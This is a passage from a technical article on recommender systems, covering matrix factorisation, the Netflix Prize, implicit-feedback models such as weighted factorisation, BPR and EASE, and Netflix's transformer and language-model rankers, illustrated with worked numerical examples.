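| Factors of *Alien* | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.07, 0.535) |
| Predicted rating | 4.0 | 4.19 |

This example holds the biases at zero. Programs usually update them too, and here each would rise to 0.1, making the new prediction 4.39.

The prediction should not jump to 5, because the factors of *Alien* also have to suit Ben, Cleo and Dev, and Ana's 5 may be partly a whim. In practice the steps are much smaller. Koren and Bell used a step size of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.02 on the Netflix data, and a more elaborate version of their model needed about 30 passes through the ratings. Takács and colleagues started from small random numbers. If every factor started with the same value, all of them would receive the same updates, and 200 factors would predict no better than one. Takács and colleagues also stopped training early,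 using held-back ratings to decide when.

*Alternating least squares* is the other common method. Finding the best user factors and film factors at the same time is hard, but if one set is fixed, finding the other is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. The program therefore fixes the user factors and solves for the film factors, then does the reverse, and repeats.

With a single factor, one round is short enough to do by hand. This example leaves out the biases and the penalty, and starts with 1 for Ana and Ben, −1 for Cleo and 0 for Dev. To find the best number for a film, we multiply each rater's number by their rating's deviation from 3, add the products, and divide by the sum of the raters' squared numbers. For *E.T.*, this is (1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) + 0 × (−2))/(1 + 1 + 0), or 1.5. The other films get 1.33 (*Alien*), 1.67 (*Blade Runner*), −1.67 (*Casablanca*) and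 −1.33 (*Dirty Dancing*). With these fixed, the same calculation on Ana's four ratings gives her 0.99. Her predicted rating of *E.T.* is 3 + 0.99 × 1.5, or 4.48 stars.

Adding a penalty of λ = 1 to the divisor would lower the number for *E.T.* from 1.5 to 1.0, a drop of a third. The number for *Alien* would fall by only a quarter because it is based on more evidence.

Koren and colleagues consider gradient descent generally easier and faster. Alternating least squares is better for a company with many computers, because it can work out each user's numbers independently of other users', and each film's independently of other films'. It is also better for data on views or purchases, where empty cells carry information and gradient descent would take too long to go through billions of cells one by one. For star ratings, the two methods differ little in accuracy. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating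 Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) lists the best Netflix scores for plain factorisation as 0.8985 with alternating least squares and 0.8998 with gradient descent.

Neither method is certain to find the best possible numbers, because either can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. Feuerverger and colleagues started from different random values and seldom got a bad result. The solutions varied slightly, and averaging several of them could beat a single model with more factors.

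### The Netflix Prize

Matrix factorisation owes much of its popularity to a contest that Netflix opened on 2 October 2006. The company offered $1 million to the first team to cut the RMSE of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%, and a progress prize of $50,000 each year until someone did. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9514, which made the target 0.8563. Predicting each film's average gave 1.0540, so the target required about the same improvement over Cinematch as Cinematch had made over film averages. According to Koren and colleagues, more than 48,000 teams from 182 countries downloaded the data.

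Besides the 100 million ratings described earlier, Netflix listed 2.8 million pairs of users and films and kept the ratings secret. These came from each user's last few ratings, so contestants had to predict later opinions from earlier ones, and people who had rated few films counted for much more than they do in the training data. Netflix split the secret ratings at random into two halves. A public leaderboard showed each entry's score on one half, the quiz set. The score on the other half, the test set, decided the winner, so teams could not win by adjusting their entries until the published score improved. On the test set, Cinematch scored 0.9525, which made the target 0.8572.

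The breakthrough came within weeks from Simon Funk, the alias of Brandyn Webb, who competed alone and described his method in blog posts. Green (2008), in *Netflix Prize*, dates the best-known post, "Try This at Home", to 11 December 2006. Funk used gradient descent on the known ratings, learning one factor at a time and fitting each new factor to the errors left by the earlier ones. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe his program as short and simple, and it beat Netflix's system, Cinematch. Funk told Piatetsky-Shapiro that he had expected only to match it. By publishing his method during the million-dollar contest, he gave other teams a common starting point.

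BellKor, a team of Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky, won the 2007 progress prize with a score 8.43% better than Cinematch's. In 2008 they joined the Austrian team BigChaos and won again with 9.46%, a gain of only about one percentage point. Teams often merged to combine their predictions. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, 2009) describes two such mergers just before a deadline, the second of which wiped out BellKor's lead.

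In 2009 BellKor and BigChaos merged with a third team, Pragmatic Theory, to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. Once a team had passed 10%, the rules gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Many of the remaining teams united as The Ensemble. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its final entry on the last day, 26 July. The Ensemble submitted its own twenty minutes later, four minutes before the close, and KDnuggets (2009) reported that The Ensemble led the public leaderboard by 10.10% to 10.09%.

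The test set gave a different result:

| | Quiz set (public) | Test set (secret) | Test set, two more digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 | 0.856704 |
| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 | 0.856714 |

Under the rules, scores were rounded to four decimal places, so the teams tied and the earlier entry won. Without rounding, the same team would have won by 0.00001. The winning entry improved on Cinematch by 10.06%, according to Netflix's announcement, quoted on a University of Maryland, Baltimore County course blog (2009). AT&T received part of the prize money because Bell and Volinsky had worked on the problem during company time, according to Fortune's *Box Office Boffo for Brainiacs* (2009). Netflix announced a second contest but later cancelled it over privacy concerns.

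Feuerverger and colleagues think a 10% improvement in accuracy was close to the best anyone could do with these data, since people rate partly on whim. That improvement does not measure how useful the winning entry was to Netflix.

### What each addition bought

Koren and Bell tested plain factorisation with 200 factors and then added two kinds of information. The table combines their results with Feuerverger and colleagues' figures for film averages and the winning entry, and with the score of the best single model in Koren's *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009). All scores are for the quiz set.

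| Model | RMSE | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average | 1.0540 | |
| Mean plus user and film biases | 0.9799 | 0.0741 |
| Adding 200 factors | 0.9009 | 0.0790 |
| Adding which films each user rated | 0.8911 | 0.0098 |
| Adding changes over time | 0.8799 | 0.0112 |
| Best single model | 0.8762 | 0.0037 |
| Winning blend | 0.8554 | 0.0208 |

**Which films each user rated.** Choosing to rate a film reveals something about a person's taste, whatever the number of stars. The extended model, SVD++, gives each film a second list of factors. It adds up these lists for all the films a user has rated, divides by the square root of the number of films and adds the result to the user's own factors. For Ana, it would use the fact that she rated *Alien* and *Casablanca* as well as her ratings of 5 and 1. Koren's later models also counted the films on Netflix's list of secret ratings, since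 being on the list showed that the user had rated them. A working service doesn't know in advance which films a person will rate, so it couldn't get the improvement that came from using this list.

**Changes over time.** Films go in and out of fashion, people become stricter or more generous, and different members of a household may use the same account. Koren and Bell let film biases change about every ten weeks and user biases drift gradually. They also gave each user a separate correction for every day on which that person rated something. In a model with only biases, letting film biases change lowered the RMSE from 0.9799 to 0.9771, and adding the gradual user drift lowered it to 0.9731. The daily corrections gave by far the largest gain, lowering it to 0.9605.

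A correction for one day doesn't apply to any other day, but Koren and Bell explain that it still improves predictions by cleaning the data. If Ana was in a good mood one evening and gave everything an extra star, the daily correction absorbs that star so that it doesn't distort her long-term factors. Accounting for time improved predictions more than adding factors did. With only 10 factors, the model with all these changes scored 0.8971, better than plain factorisation with 200.

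**Ratings per day.** Pragmatic Theory noticed that the number of films a user rated in one day helped to predict the ratings. Koren suggests that people who rate many films at once are recalling films they saw long ago, and that people remember some films only if they loved them and others only if they hated them. This is plausible, but Koren did not test it directly. Giving each film a separate bias for busy and quiet days lowered the RMSE of a model without factors from 0.9555 to 0.9278, clearly better than Cinematch, although the model did not account for which kinds of film each person liked. Most of the benefit disappeared once Koren added factors. A low RMSE is therefore weak evidence that a system recommends well, because much of the error in predicted ratings has little to do with personal taste.

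Blending, or averaging several predictions, reduces the error when the predictions are wrong in different ways. If two predictors each had an RMSE of 0.9 and their errors were unrelated, their average would have an RMSE of 0.64. Real predictors are trained on the same ratings and have similar errors, so the gain is much smaller. Koren and colleagues' progress-prize entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of factorisation.

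Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) reported in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that neighbourhood methods are less accurate than factor models on their own but work very well in a blend of models, because their errors are different. The team trained each new model until it most improved the blend, often past the point where the model itself was most accurate.

Adding more predictors brought quickly diminishing returns. In 2009 Koren used a large collection of decision trees to blend 24 of BellKor's predictors and got an RMSE of 0.8664. A selection of 75 predictors from the whole team gave 0.8606, and all 454 gave 0.8603. The final entry was a further blend of many such results.

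The contest also showed how much depends on careful tuning. Rendle and colleagues traced how scores improved for plain factorisation, without any of these additions. Funk's version had an RMSE of 0.93 on the ratings that Netflix set aside for checking, and other teams later reached 0.8985 on the quiz set with the same basic model. The quiz set was slightly easier, but that accounts for only about 0.007 of the difference.

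Researchers had no such incentive to improve old methods on other data. For a popular set of 10 million MovieLens ratings, papers published over five years reported steady progress over plain factorisation, whose RMSE they gave as 0.803 or 0.8256. Rendle and colleagues reran plain factorisation with better settings and got 0.7720, which beat several of the newer methods. A Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of factors, scored 0.7633, against 0.7634 for the best new method. Adding the time of each rating and the record of who rated what lowered its RMSE to 0.7485. So two of the additions that worked on Netflix's data also worked on another set of film ratings, and the five years of reported progress came largely from comparisons with badly tuned baselines. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with more tuning.

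### What the factors mean

Funk stressed that his program was given no film titles, only a hundred million facts of the form "user 17538 gives movie 4819 a rating of 3". Yet the factors often look meaningful. Koren and colleagues mapped selected Netflix films by the first two factors. The first factor separated crude comedies and horror films for a young male audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, from more serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second separated quirky independent films from mainstream ones like *Armageddon*. *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle of the map.

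The researchers supplied these descriptions after looking at the map, and other descriptions might fit as well. Two factors also leave out a lot. For example, *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are next to each other on the map, but a third factor separates them.

A deeper difficulty is that the ratings don't determine the axes. Rotating both Ana's factors, (0.8, 0.4), and those of *Alien*, (1.0, 0.5), by 90 degrees gives (−0.4, 0.8) and (−0.5, 1.0), whose dot product is still 1.0. Rotating every user and film by the same angle leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes what the first number means. Researchers often choose the axes so that the first factor accounts for as much of the predictions as possible, the second for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. This makes the maps easier to read, but it is only a convention.

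Netflix has to deal with this problem in practice. Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, compared the same users' factors in two versions of a Netflix model trained two weeks apart. The average cosine similarity was 0.013, but it rose to 0.82 after they aligned the axes of the two versions, which changed no predictions. The models had learned much the same thing, but other software that took the raw factors as input would have failed after each retraining. Recalculating the old factors every time can be impractical. In their example, a program that samples 10 million users a day and learns from three months of data would need 900 million new lists of factors.

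Turning the axes doesn't affect the similarity between two films in the same model, because the angle between them stays the same. Stretching an axis does. Suppose we divide the first factor of every film by 4 and multiply the first factor of every user by 4. Every dot product is unchanged, but the similarities are not:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.8, 0.4) | (3.2, 0.4) |
| *Alien* | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5) |
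| *Casablanca* | (−1.0, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| Predicted ratings of the two films | 4.0 and 2.4 | 4.0 and 2.4 |
| Cosine similarity of the two films | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The same model can thus make *Alien* and *Casablanca* seem either opposite or very similar. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved for linear models, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, that whether this can happen in practice depends on the penalty. The usual penalty, used in this section, counts the squares of the user factors and the film factors separately. For Ana and the two films, these squares add up to 3.3 before the rescaling and 11.0 after it, so the penalty favours the original numbers. With this penalty, the similarities are uniquely determined. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) had already noted that such penalties limit the freedom to rescale.

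Some models instead penalise the size of the predictions, which can make them more accurate on new data. Rescaling the factors then leaves the penalty unchanged, so the similarities are arbitrary. Steck and colleagues worked out an extreme case, with as many factors as items, in which one permissible scaling makes every item completely unlike every other. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items from five known groups, and found that different scalings of the same model gave very different item similarities. A unique answer need not be a good one either, and they left open whether the usual penalty produces the most meaningful similarities.

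*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training rather than the measure. If the program keeps every film's list of factors at length 1 while it learns, it can no longer stretch the axes freely. Rescaling the lists to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions. The published proof overlooks rescalings that stretch one axis and shrink another so that the lengths stay the same. These are possible for two films like those in the table, but almost never for a large and varied catalogue, so the conclusion should hold in practice. Fixing the lengths also changes the model, so a service would have to check that its predictions don't get worse. The simplest precaution is to use the factors only to predict ratings through the dot product, as they were trained to do.

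Researchers can design the model so that its factors are readable. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) treats each factor as an imaginary typical viewer who has a rating for every film, within the normal scale. Each real user is a mixture of these viewers, in shares that add up to 100%. If one typical viewer gives *E.T.* 5 stars and another gives it 2, someone who is 80% the first and 20% the second gets a prediction of 4.4. Under mild conditions there is essentially only one solution, so the axes can't be turned or stretched freely. *From latent factors to language* (2025) used this method as the basis for explanations written by a language model.

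Other researchers look for meaning in the factors after training. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a factorisation of Amazon fashion data with 20 factors per item. This type of network rewrites each item's factors as a combination of a few components from a larger set, and the hope was that each component would represent one recognisable feature.

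## Ranking from views, clicks and purchases

The factor models described so far learn from star ratings, which are scarce on most services. Some services have no way of collecting ratings, and many users never give one. Records of behaviour are far more plentiful. Netflix's members generate hundreds of billions of recorded events, including plays, additions to a list and the occasional thumbs-up, according to *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new ranking model at the company.

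Star ratings also measure how good people think a film is, which a service rarely needs to know. Ana may think a five-hour documentary deserves 5 stars and still never choose it on a weekday evening. A home page should rank films by how likely she is to watch and enjoy them, and her past choices are a closer measure of that than her ratings.

The switch loses information, though. If we turn the small table of ratings into a viewing record, with a 1 wherever there is a rating, Ben and Cleo get identical rows because both have seen all five films, although their tastes are nearly opposite. Real viewing records are more informative, because people choosing from thousands of films mostly pick those they expect to like.

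### The meaning of an empty cell

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) described the difficulties of working with implicit feedback, which they met while building a recommender for a digital television service. Koren and Volinsky were also on the BellKor team in the Netflix Prize, but the methods that worked on the contest's star ratings did not work on viewing data.

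A model that learns from star ratings can skip the empty cells, because the known ratings include both high and low scores. In a viewing record, every filled cell holds a 1, so a model that skips the empty cells can fit the data perfectly by predicting 1 for everything. The model has to use the empty cells, because they contain any evidence of dislike. But a viewer may have missed a programme because she dislikes it, has never heard of it, or was out that evening.

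The amounts in the filled cells can mislead too, because watching something more doesn't mean liking it more. A person may watch a favourite film once and a tolerable series every week. Repeated viewing does show that the choice was no accident, so Hu and colleagues concluded that the amount of viewing measures *confidence*, while a star rating measures preference.

### Weighted matrix factorisation

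Their model splits each cell into two numbers. The preference is 1 if the person watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence starts at 1 for every cell and grows with viewing:

confidence = 1 + α × amount watched

With α at 40, a value that worked well in their tests, one complete viewing counts 41 times as much as an empty cell. The model then looks for user factors and item factors that minimise this total:

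Σ confidence × (preference − user factors · item factors)² + λ × Σ (user factors² + item factors²)

The first sum covers every cell, including the empty ones. Ana's empty cell for *E.T.* therefore counts as evidence that she doesn't want to watch it, but its weight is so low that evidence from similar viewers can easily outweigh it.

Hu and colleagues had about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes, or 5.1 billion cells, of which 32 million held any viewing. Because 5.1 billion cells were too many for gradient descent, they used alternating least squares and found a way to avoid visiting the empty ones.

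For example, suppose a one-factor model currently has the numbers below for the five films, and a new viewer, Finn, has watched *Alien* once and *E.T.* twice. To keep the figures small, α is 2 and the penalty λ is 1.

| | *Alien* | *Blade Runner* | *Casablanca* | *Dirty Dancing* | *E.T.* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film's number | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Finn's viewings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
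| Confidence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The numerator of Finn's best number is the sum of confidence × film number over the films he watched, or 3 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7 = 6.2. The denominator is the sum of confidence × film number² over all five films, plus the penalty, or 6.57. His number is therefore 6.2 / 6.57 = 0.94. His predicted preference is 0.94 × 0.8 = 0.75 for *Blade Runner* and 0.09 for *Casablanca*.

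Only the bottom of the fraction involves films Finn hasn't watched. With every confidence set to 1, the squares of the film numbers add up to 1.99. This sum is the same for every user, so the program computes it once. For Finn, it then adds only the extra confidence on the two films he watched, 2 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.49 = 3.58, and the penalty. The result is again 6.57, without any separate calculation for the three films he hasn't watched.

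With 100 factors, the shared sum becomes a 100-by-100 table, but it saves work in the same way. The average set-top box had tuned in to about 107 of the 17,000 programmes, so the algorithm doesn't have to process more than 99% of the cells one by one, though they still count towards the answer. About ten rounds of solving for users and then for items were usually enough.

When people leave a television on one channel, the later programmes are weak evidence of their taste, so Hu and colleagues halved the viewing credited to the third programme after a change of channel and cut the credit for the fifth by about 98%. Some recorders had stored the same show hundreds of times in four weeks, so they also replaced the amount watched with its logarithm. Under their formula, 100 viewings count only about 25% more than one. Watching 1% of a programme also gets three quarters of the weight of watching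 all of it, which seems far too much. They mentioned a minimum viewing time as another option.

To test the model, they trained it on four weeks of viewing and used it to rank all the programmes for each box. They then checked where the programmes watched in the fifth week appeared in those rankings, leaving out any the household had already seen. A position of 0% is the top of the list, and a random order would average 50%.

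| Method | Average position of watched programmes |
|---|---|
| Most popular programmes for everyone | 16.46% |
| Factors fitted to the raw viewing amounts | 13.40% |
| Similar items, using cosine similarity | 10.74% |
| Factors fitted to yes/no preferences, all cells equal | 10.49% |
| Factors fitted to yes/no preferences with confidence weights | 8.56% |

The factor models compared here have 100 factors, and using 200 improved the full model's score to 8.35%. A factor model that treated viewing amounts as ratings did worse than the older method of matching items, so the full model's whole advantage over that method comes from separating preference from confidence. The full model ranked popular programmes much more accurately than obscure ones. Surprisingly, it did no better for households that watched a great deal. Hu and colleagues suspected that several people with different tastes were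 sharing those televisions.

Their method also makes its recommendations explainable, which is unusual for a factor model. With the item factors fixed, a user's factors can be computed directly from what that user watched, so any prediction can be written as a sum with one term per watched programme. One viewer's recommendation for *Spider-Man* came mainly from cartoons about Batman and Superman. The explanations were accurate but incomplete, because the five largest terms made up only 35 to 40% of each prediction they examined.

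The weakest part of the model is the equal treatment of empty cells. A programme shown at four in the morning and one shown opposite a viewer's favourite series both get a confidence of 1, although not watching either is weak evidence of the viewer's taste. Hu and colleagues knew this and kept the uniform value because the shortcut depends on it. The size of that value relative to the weights on the filled cells matters a great deal. In *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that the model predicts 1 everywhere if the empty cells have zero weight, and 0 everywhere if their weight is very large. They brought the 2008 method level with much newer ones by tuning this weight together with the penalty and using thousands of factors instead of a few hundred.

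### Bayesian personalised ranking

A recommender only has to put items in the right order. It doesn't matter whether *E.T.* scores 0.3 or 0.7 for Ana, as long as it ranks above the films she would like less. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) therefore argued in *BPR* that a model should learn the order itself. They pointed out that the usual training data label every film Ana hasn't watched 0, yet those are the films the service will need to rank for her. A model flexible enough to fit these data exactly would give all those films the same score and could not rank them. The usual approach works only because regularisation prevents such an exact fit.

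Their alternative, *Bayesian personalised ranking*, trains on pairs. If Ana has watched *Alien* but not *E.T.*, the method assumes that she prefers *Alien*. It assumes nothing about two films she has watched, or about two she hasn't. The model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that Ana prefers *Alien* to *E.T.* = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of *Alien* − score of *E.T.*))

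If two items have equal scores, the user has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a lead of 3 raises the chance for the higher-scoring item to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the assumed preferences as probable as possible, with the usual penalty on large parameter values. The scores can come from any model, including matrix factorisation.

For each pair, the program nudges three lists of factors. Ana's move towards those of the watched film and away from those of the unwatched one, the watched film's move towards hers, and the unwatched film's move away. The size of the nudge is the step size times the probability the model still gives to the wrong order, so pairs it already orders confidently have almost no effect. Suppose *E.T.* has the factors (0.5, 1.0), the step size is 0.1 and there is no penalty:

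| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's factors | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.823, 0.377) |
| Factors of *Alien* | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.036, 0.518) |
| Factors of *E.T.* | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.464, 0.982) |
| Lead of *Alien* over *E.T.* | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the assumed order | 55% | 57% |

Every film a person has watched forms a pair with every film they haven't. The Netflix contest data would produce up to 1.8 trillion such pairs, too many to go through even once. Going through them in order is also a bad idea, because thousands of consecutive pairs would involve the same person and the same watched film. Rendle and colleagues drew the pairs at random, and their model improved much faster than when they worked user by user. It often stopped improving after far fewer draws than there are pairs in the data.

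The objective is a smooth version of a standard measure, the share of watched–unwatched pairs that a ranking puts in the right order. The count of correct pairs can't guide training directly, because a tiny change in the factors usually leaves it the same. The measure weights every pair equally, so a mistake between positions 9,000 and 9,001 counts as much as one between positions 1 and 2, even though users see only the top of the list.

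The method's assumption is also false in the cases that matter most for recommendation. Ana may well love *E.T.*, and the example has just moved it further down her ranking. The harm is limited because each unwatched film comes up rarely for any one person, and examples from viewers who did watch *E.T.* keep moving its factors towards theirs. If Ana's factors resemble those viewers' factors, its score for her rises again.

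The argument for training models directly on rankings has held up less well in practice than in theory. In their 2021 comparison, Rendle and colleagues were struck that weighted factorisation, which is trained to predict 0s and 1s, did as well as models trained on rankings. The 2009 objection still applies to a model that fits its data exactly, but no sensible service uses one.

### EASE: a linear model with an exact solution

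Both of these methods compress people and items into short lists of factors. In *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (2019), Harald Steck of Netflix proposed a model called EASE, which has no factors and instead learns one weight for every ordered pair of items. A film's score for a user is the sum of the weights from each film the user has watched to that film. This is Amazon's item-based method, except that EASE learns the weights instead of taking them from a similarity formula.

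EASE chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the 1s and 0s in the viewing record, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without another constraint, the best solution would be nearly useless, because the model could predict each film from itself. EASE therefore sets each film's weight on itself to zero, so the model has to predict each film from the others.

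This problem has a *closed-form solution*, a formula that gives the best weights directly, without repeated small steps:

1. Count how many people watched each film, and how many watched each pair of films. Put the counts in a square table, with the single-film counts on the diagonal.
2. Add λ to every number on the diagonal.
3. Invert the table. The inverse, P, is the table that gives 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere when multiplied by the original.
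4. The weight from film *i* to film *j* is −P(*i*, *j*) / P(*j*, *j*).

Suppose three people watched *Jaws*, three watched *Rocky*, and two of them watched both. With a penalty of 1, the table has 4s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/3 on the diagonal and −1/6 elsewhere, so the weight of each film on the other is (1/6)/(1/3), or 0.5. With only two films, dividing the two shared viewers by one film's three viewers plus the penalty gives the same result. Without the penalty, the weight would be 2/3, the share of one film's viewers who also saw the other.

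The inverse becomes useful with a third film. Five people have watched these films as follows:

| | *Jaws* | *Rocky* | *Grease* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | yes | | |
| Viewer 2 | yes | yes | |
| Viewer 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Viewer 4 | | yes | yes |
| Viewer 5 | | | yes |

*Jaws* and *Grease* have one viewer in common, so their cosine similarity is 0.33 and an item-based method would recommend one to people who watched the other. EASE gives them a weight of exactly 0, because the one person who saw both also saw *Rocky*, which already accounts for the overlap. The weight from *Rocky* to *Jaws* stays at 0.5. Steck therefore argues that the correct measure of similarity is the inverse, not the table that neighbourhood methods use. His proof covers only data with a bell-shaped distribution, which 1s and 0s don't have, but the same formula minimises the squared error for any data.

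Weights can also be negative. Suppose four people watched *Rocky*. Two of them also watched *Jaws*, and the other two also watched *Grease*. One more person watched only *Jaws*, and another watched only *Grease*. The weight between *Jaws* and *Grease* is then −0.25, so having watched *Grease* counts against *Jaws*. About 60% of the weights that Steck's model learned from real data were negative. When he set the negative weights to zero, accuracy fell to about that of SLIM, an older linear method that allows only positive weights. Purchase records don't state dislikes, but EASE can still learn that buyers of one item tend to avoid another.

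EASE takes a few lines of code and has one setting to tune, λ. Training took under two minutes on the Netflix data, while other researchers had needed about two weeks to find good settings for SLIM. This comparison slightly overstates EASE's advantage, because the two minutes cover only one value of λ. EASE ranked items better than every neural network in Steck's comparison on the Netflix data, but the best network did slightly better on a set of MovieLens ratings.

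Short individual histories hardly affect EASE, because it uses only the counts, and more users make up for less data on each. When a user watches another film, the program adds that film's row of weights to the user's scores, without retraining. The size of the catalogue limits EASE. For Netflix's 17,769 films it stores about 316 million weights, but a million products would need a trillion, or about four terabytes of memory. The inversion also takes roughly a thousand times as much work for ten times as many items. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists variants that keep only some of the weights, so they can handle larger catalogues.

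### Two-tower models

A plain factor model looks up a stored list of numbers for Ana and another for *Alien*, while a *two-tower* model calculates each list with a neural network. The user tower takes in what the service knows about Ana, such as her history, country and device, and the item tower takes in a film's title, genre or pictures. The score is still the dot product of the two lists, and, as in Bayesian personalised ranking, training raises the score of the item a person chose above the scores of items they didn't.

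This design suits the retrieval stage because the service can run the item tower in advance and needs to run only the user tower when Ana arrives. If she has just watched something, her list changes at once without retraining. However, the towers work separately until the final dot product, so neither can use facts about Ana and a film together, such as how often she has already scrolled past it. The ranking model uses those facts instead.

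Netflix also uses two-tower models to choose which assets, such as artwork, to show for a title. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how large general models first turn the contents of each asset into a list of numbers, which Netflix keeps in a central store for the item towers to read. Engineers can add a new version of the numbers, test it and return to the old one without rebuilding the recommenders that use them.

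### Netflix's foundation model

Weighted factorisation, Bayesian personalised ranking and EASE ignore the order of events, so they score films the same way whether Ana watched *Alien* last night or six years ago. A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, processes a sequence and learns how much each earlier element should influence the prediction of the next one. In a recommender, the elements are a person's actions rather than the pieces of words used in a language model.

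Netflix has built much of its personalisation around such a model. The company published an account of it in March 2025, according to ZenML's database of case studies. In a talk later that year, *One model to rule recommendations*, Feng (2025) explained why. The home page needs an order for its rows and for the titles in each row, while search and the children's page have different needs. Netflix had a specialised model for each task, and each one reworked the same viewing histories into slightly different inputs. The company had to build most of a model from scratch for every new use.

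The replacement, which Netflix calls a foundation model, learns from the histories once. Each event includes the title, when the event happened, the country and device, the page and row where the title appeared, what the member did and for how long. The model mainly learns to predict the next title, but it can also learn to predict the type of action or its length. Engineers can give some events more weight than others. Feng reported a notable gain from predicting several events ahead, which puts less emphasis on the next click.

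Over two to two and a half years, Netflix's model grew from at most ten million parameters to about a billion, with more training data at each step. Feng said that recommendations kept improving, but he gave no figures. Netflix stopped at about a billion because a larger model would be too slow and expensive to run for each request, unless engineers trained a smaller copy of it.

Other teams at Netflix build the model into a larger network, adapt a copy to their own task, or take its lists of numbers for members and titles from the central store. The last option requires the lists to stay comparable from one version to the next, which Zielnicki and Hsiao achieved by aligning the axes.

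### GenRec: a viewing history as text

A transformer trained only on viewing events has no information about the world outside the service. A language model's training text covers films, actors and genres, so a natural next step is to give it a person's history in words. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to do this, mixing special symbols for items into ordinary text. The model predicts the next symbol or word, so it can recommend an item or write a reason for recommending it.

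Netflix's version is GenRec, which Li and colleagues tested against the ranking model the company had refined for years. They write that language models without adaptation recommend globally popular titles too often, invent titles that Netflix doesn't have, miss business rules and personalise little. They report no measurements of the popularity problem, but it is plausible, since the most popular films are probably also the most written about.

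Netflix adapts an open-source language model in two phases. It first trains the model on its own data so that the model learns the catalogue and how members behave. This produces a general-purpose model, which the company rarely updates. Netflix then trains that model to rank titles, using examples of what members went on to watch. It runs this second phase more often, to keep up with new releases and changing tastes. Examples that predict long-term satisfaction count for more, so the model doesn't learn simply to encourage binge-watching.

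The input is a written account of the member's country, device and viewing history. The cost of running the model grows with the length of this text, so Li and colleagues dropped very short plays, merged binge sessions into single entries and kept the details of strong signals such as a thumbs-up. This cut the text from about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,700 and reduced the cost by the same proportion, with almost no loss of accuracy.

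GenRec's language model condenses the whole text into one list of numbers. A *ranking head*, an extra layer at the end, combines this list with a learned list for each title in the catalogue to score that title. GenRec can't recommend a film that Netflix doesn't have, because only titles in the catalogue have a list. It also scores all of them in one pass, which takes much less computation than generating names word by word. This closely resembles matrix factorisation. The titles' numbers still come from what members watched, but the language model computes the user's factors.

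The existing ranker relied on thousands of hand-built input features. GenRec used far fewer signals, and its second phase needed about a fortieth as many labelled examples. The overall reduction in data is smaller because the first phase also learned from Netflix's data, but the smaller second phase makes frequent retraining less work.

Li and colleagues first compared the two rankers on recorded data, using the *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right title. First place scores 1 and fifth place 0.2. GenRec scored about 1.6% higher than the existing ranker, in relative terms. The first phase of training had raised this kind of score by 10 to 20% over an unadapted language model. The second phase added another 35 to 50%, and this gain grew to about 80% after two weeks, as the first-phase model went out of date.

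Netflix then ran a live A/B test on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks, in parts of the service that compute their rankings in advance. The company's core measure, which it doesn't name, rose by 0.006%, a tiny but statistically significant change. In Yandex's test of a single-model recommender, a difference about forty times larger was not statistically significant, presumably because far fewer people took part. For Netflix, the more important finding may be that a model with so little hand-built input could match one that had years of tuning. The test doesn't settle whether the gain is worth the cost of running a language model.

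Netflix is also testing a single transformer that generates the entire home page, row by row, from the member's history and the current request (*GenPage*, 2026). InfoQ's *How Netflix Built GenPage* (2026) reports higher engagement and a shorter wait than with the company's chain of separate models.

### What collaborative signals add to a language model

Experiments so far suggest that a language model badly needs evidence about who watched which films, even if it already knows that *Alien* and *Blade Runner* are science fiction. Hossain, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, took user and item factors from weighted matrix factorisation, the 2008 method, and fed them into a language model with 3 billion parameters. Two small networks converted the factors into the form in which the model receives words. The researchers trained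 these networks first, then trained them together with the language model.

The table gives the share of cases in which the item a person chose next was among the model's top ten.

| Data | Language model, item codes only | With collaborative factors | Best conventional recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 0.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| Last.fm music | 2.8% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| MovieLens films | 10.9% | 17.9% | 24.0% |

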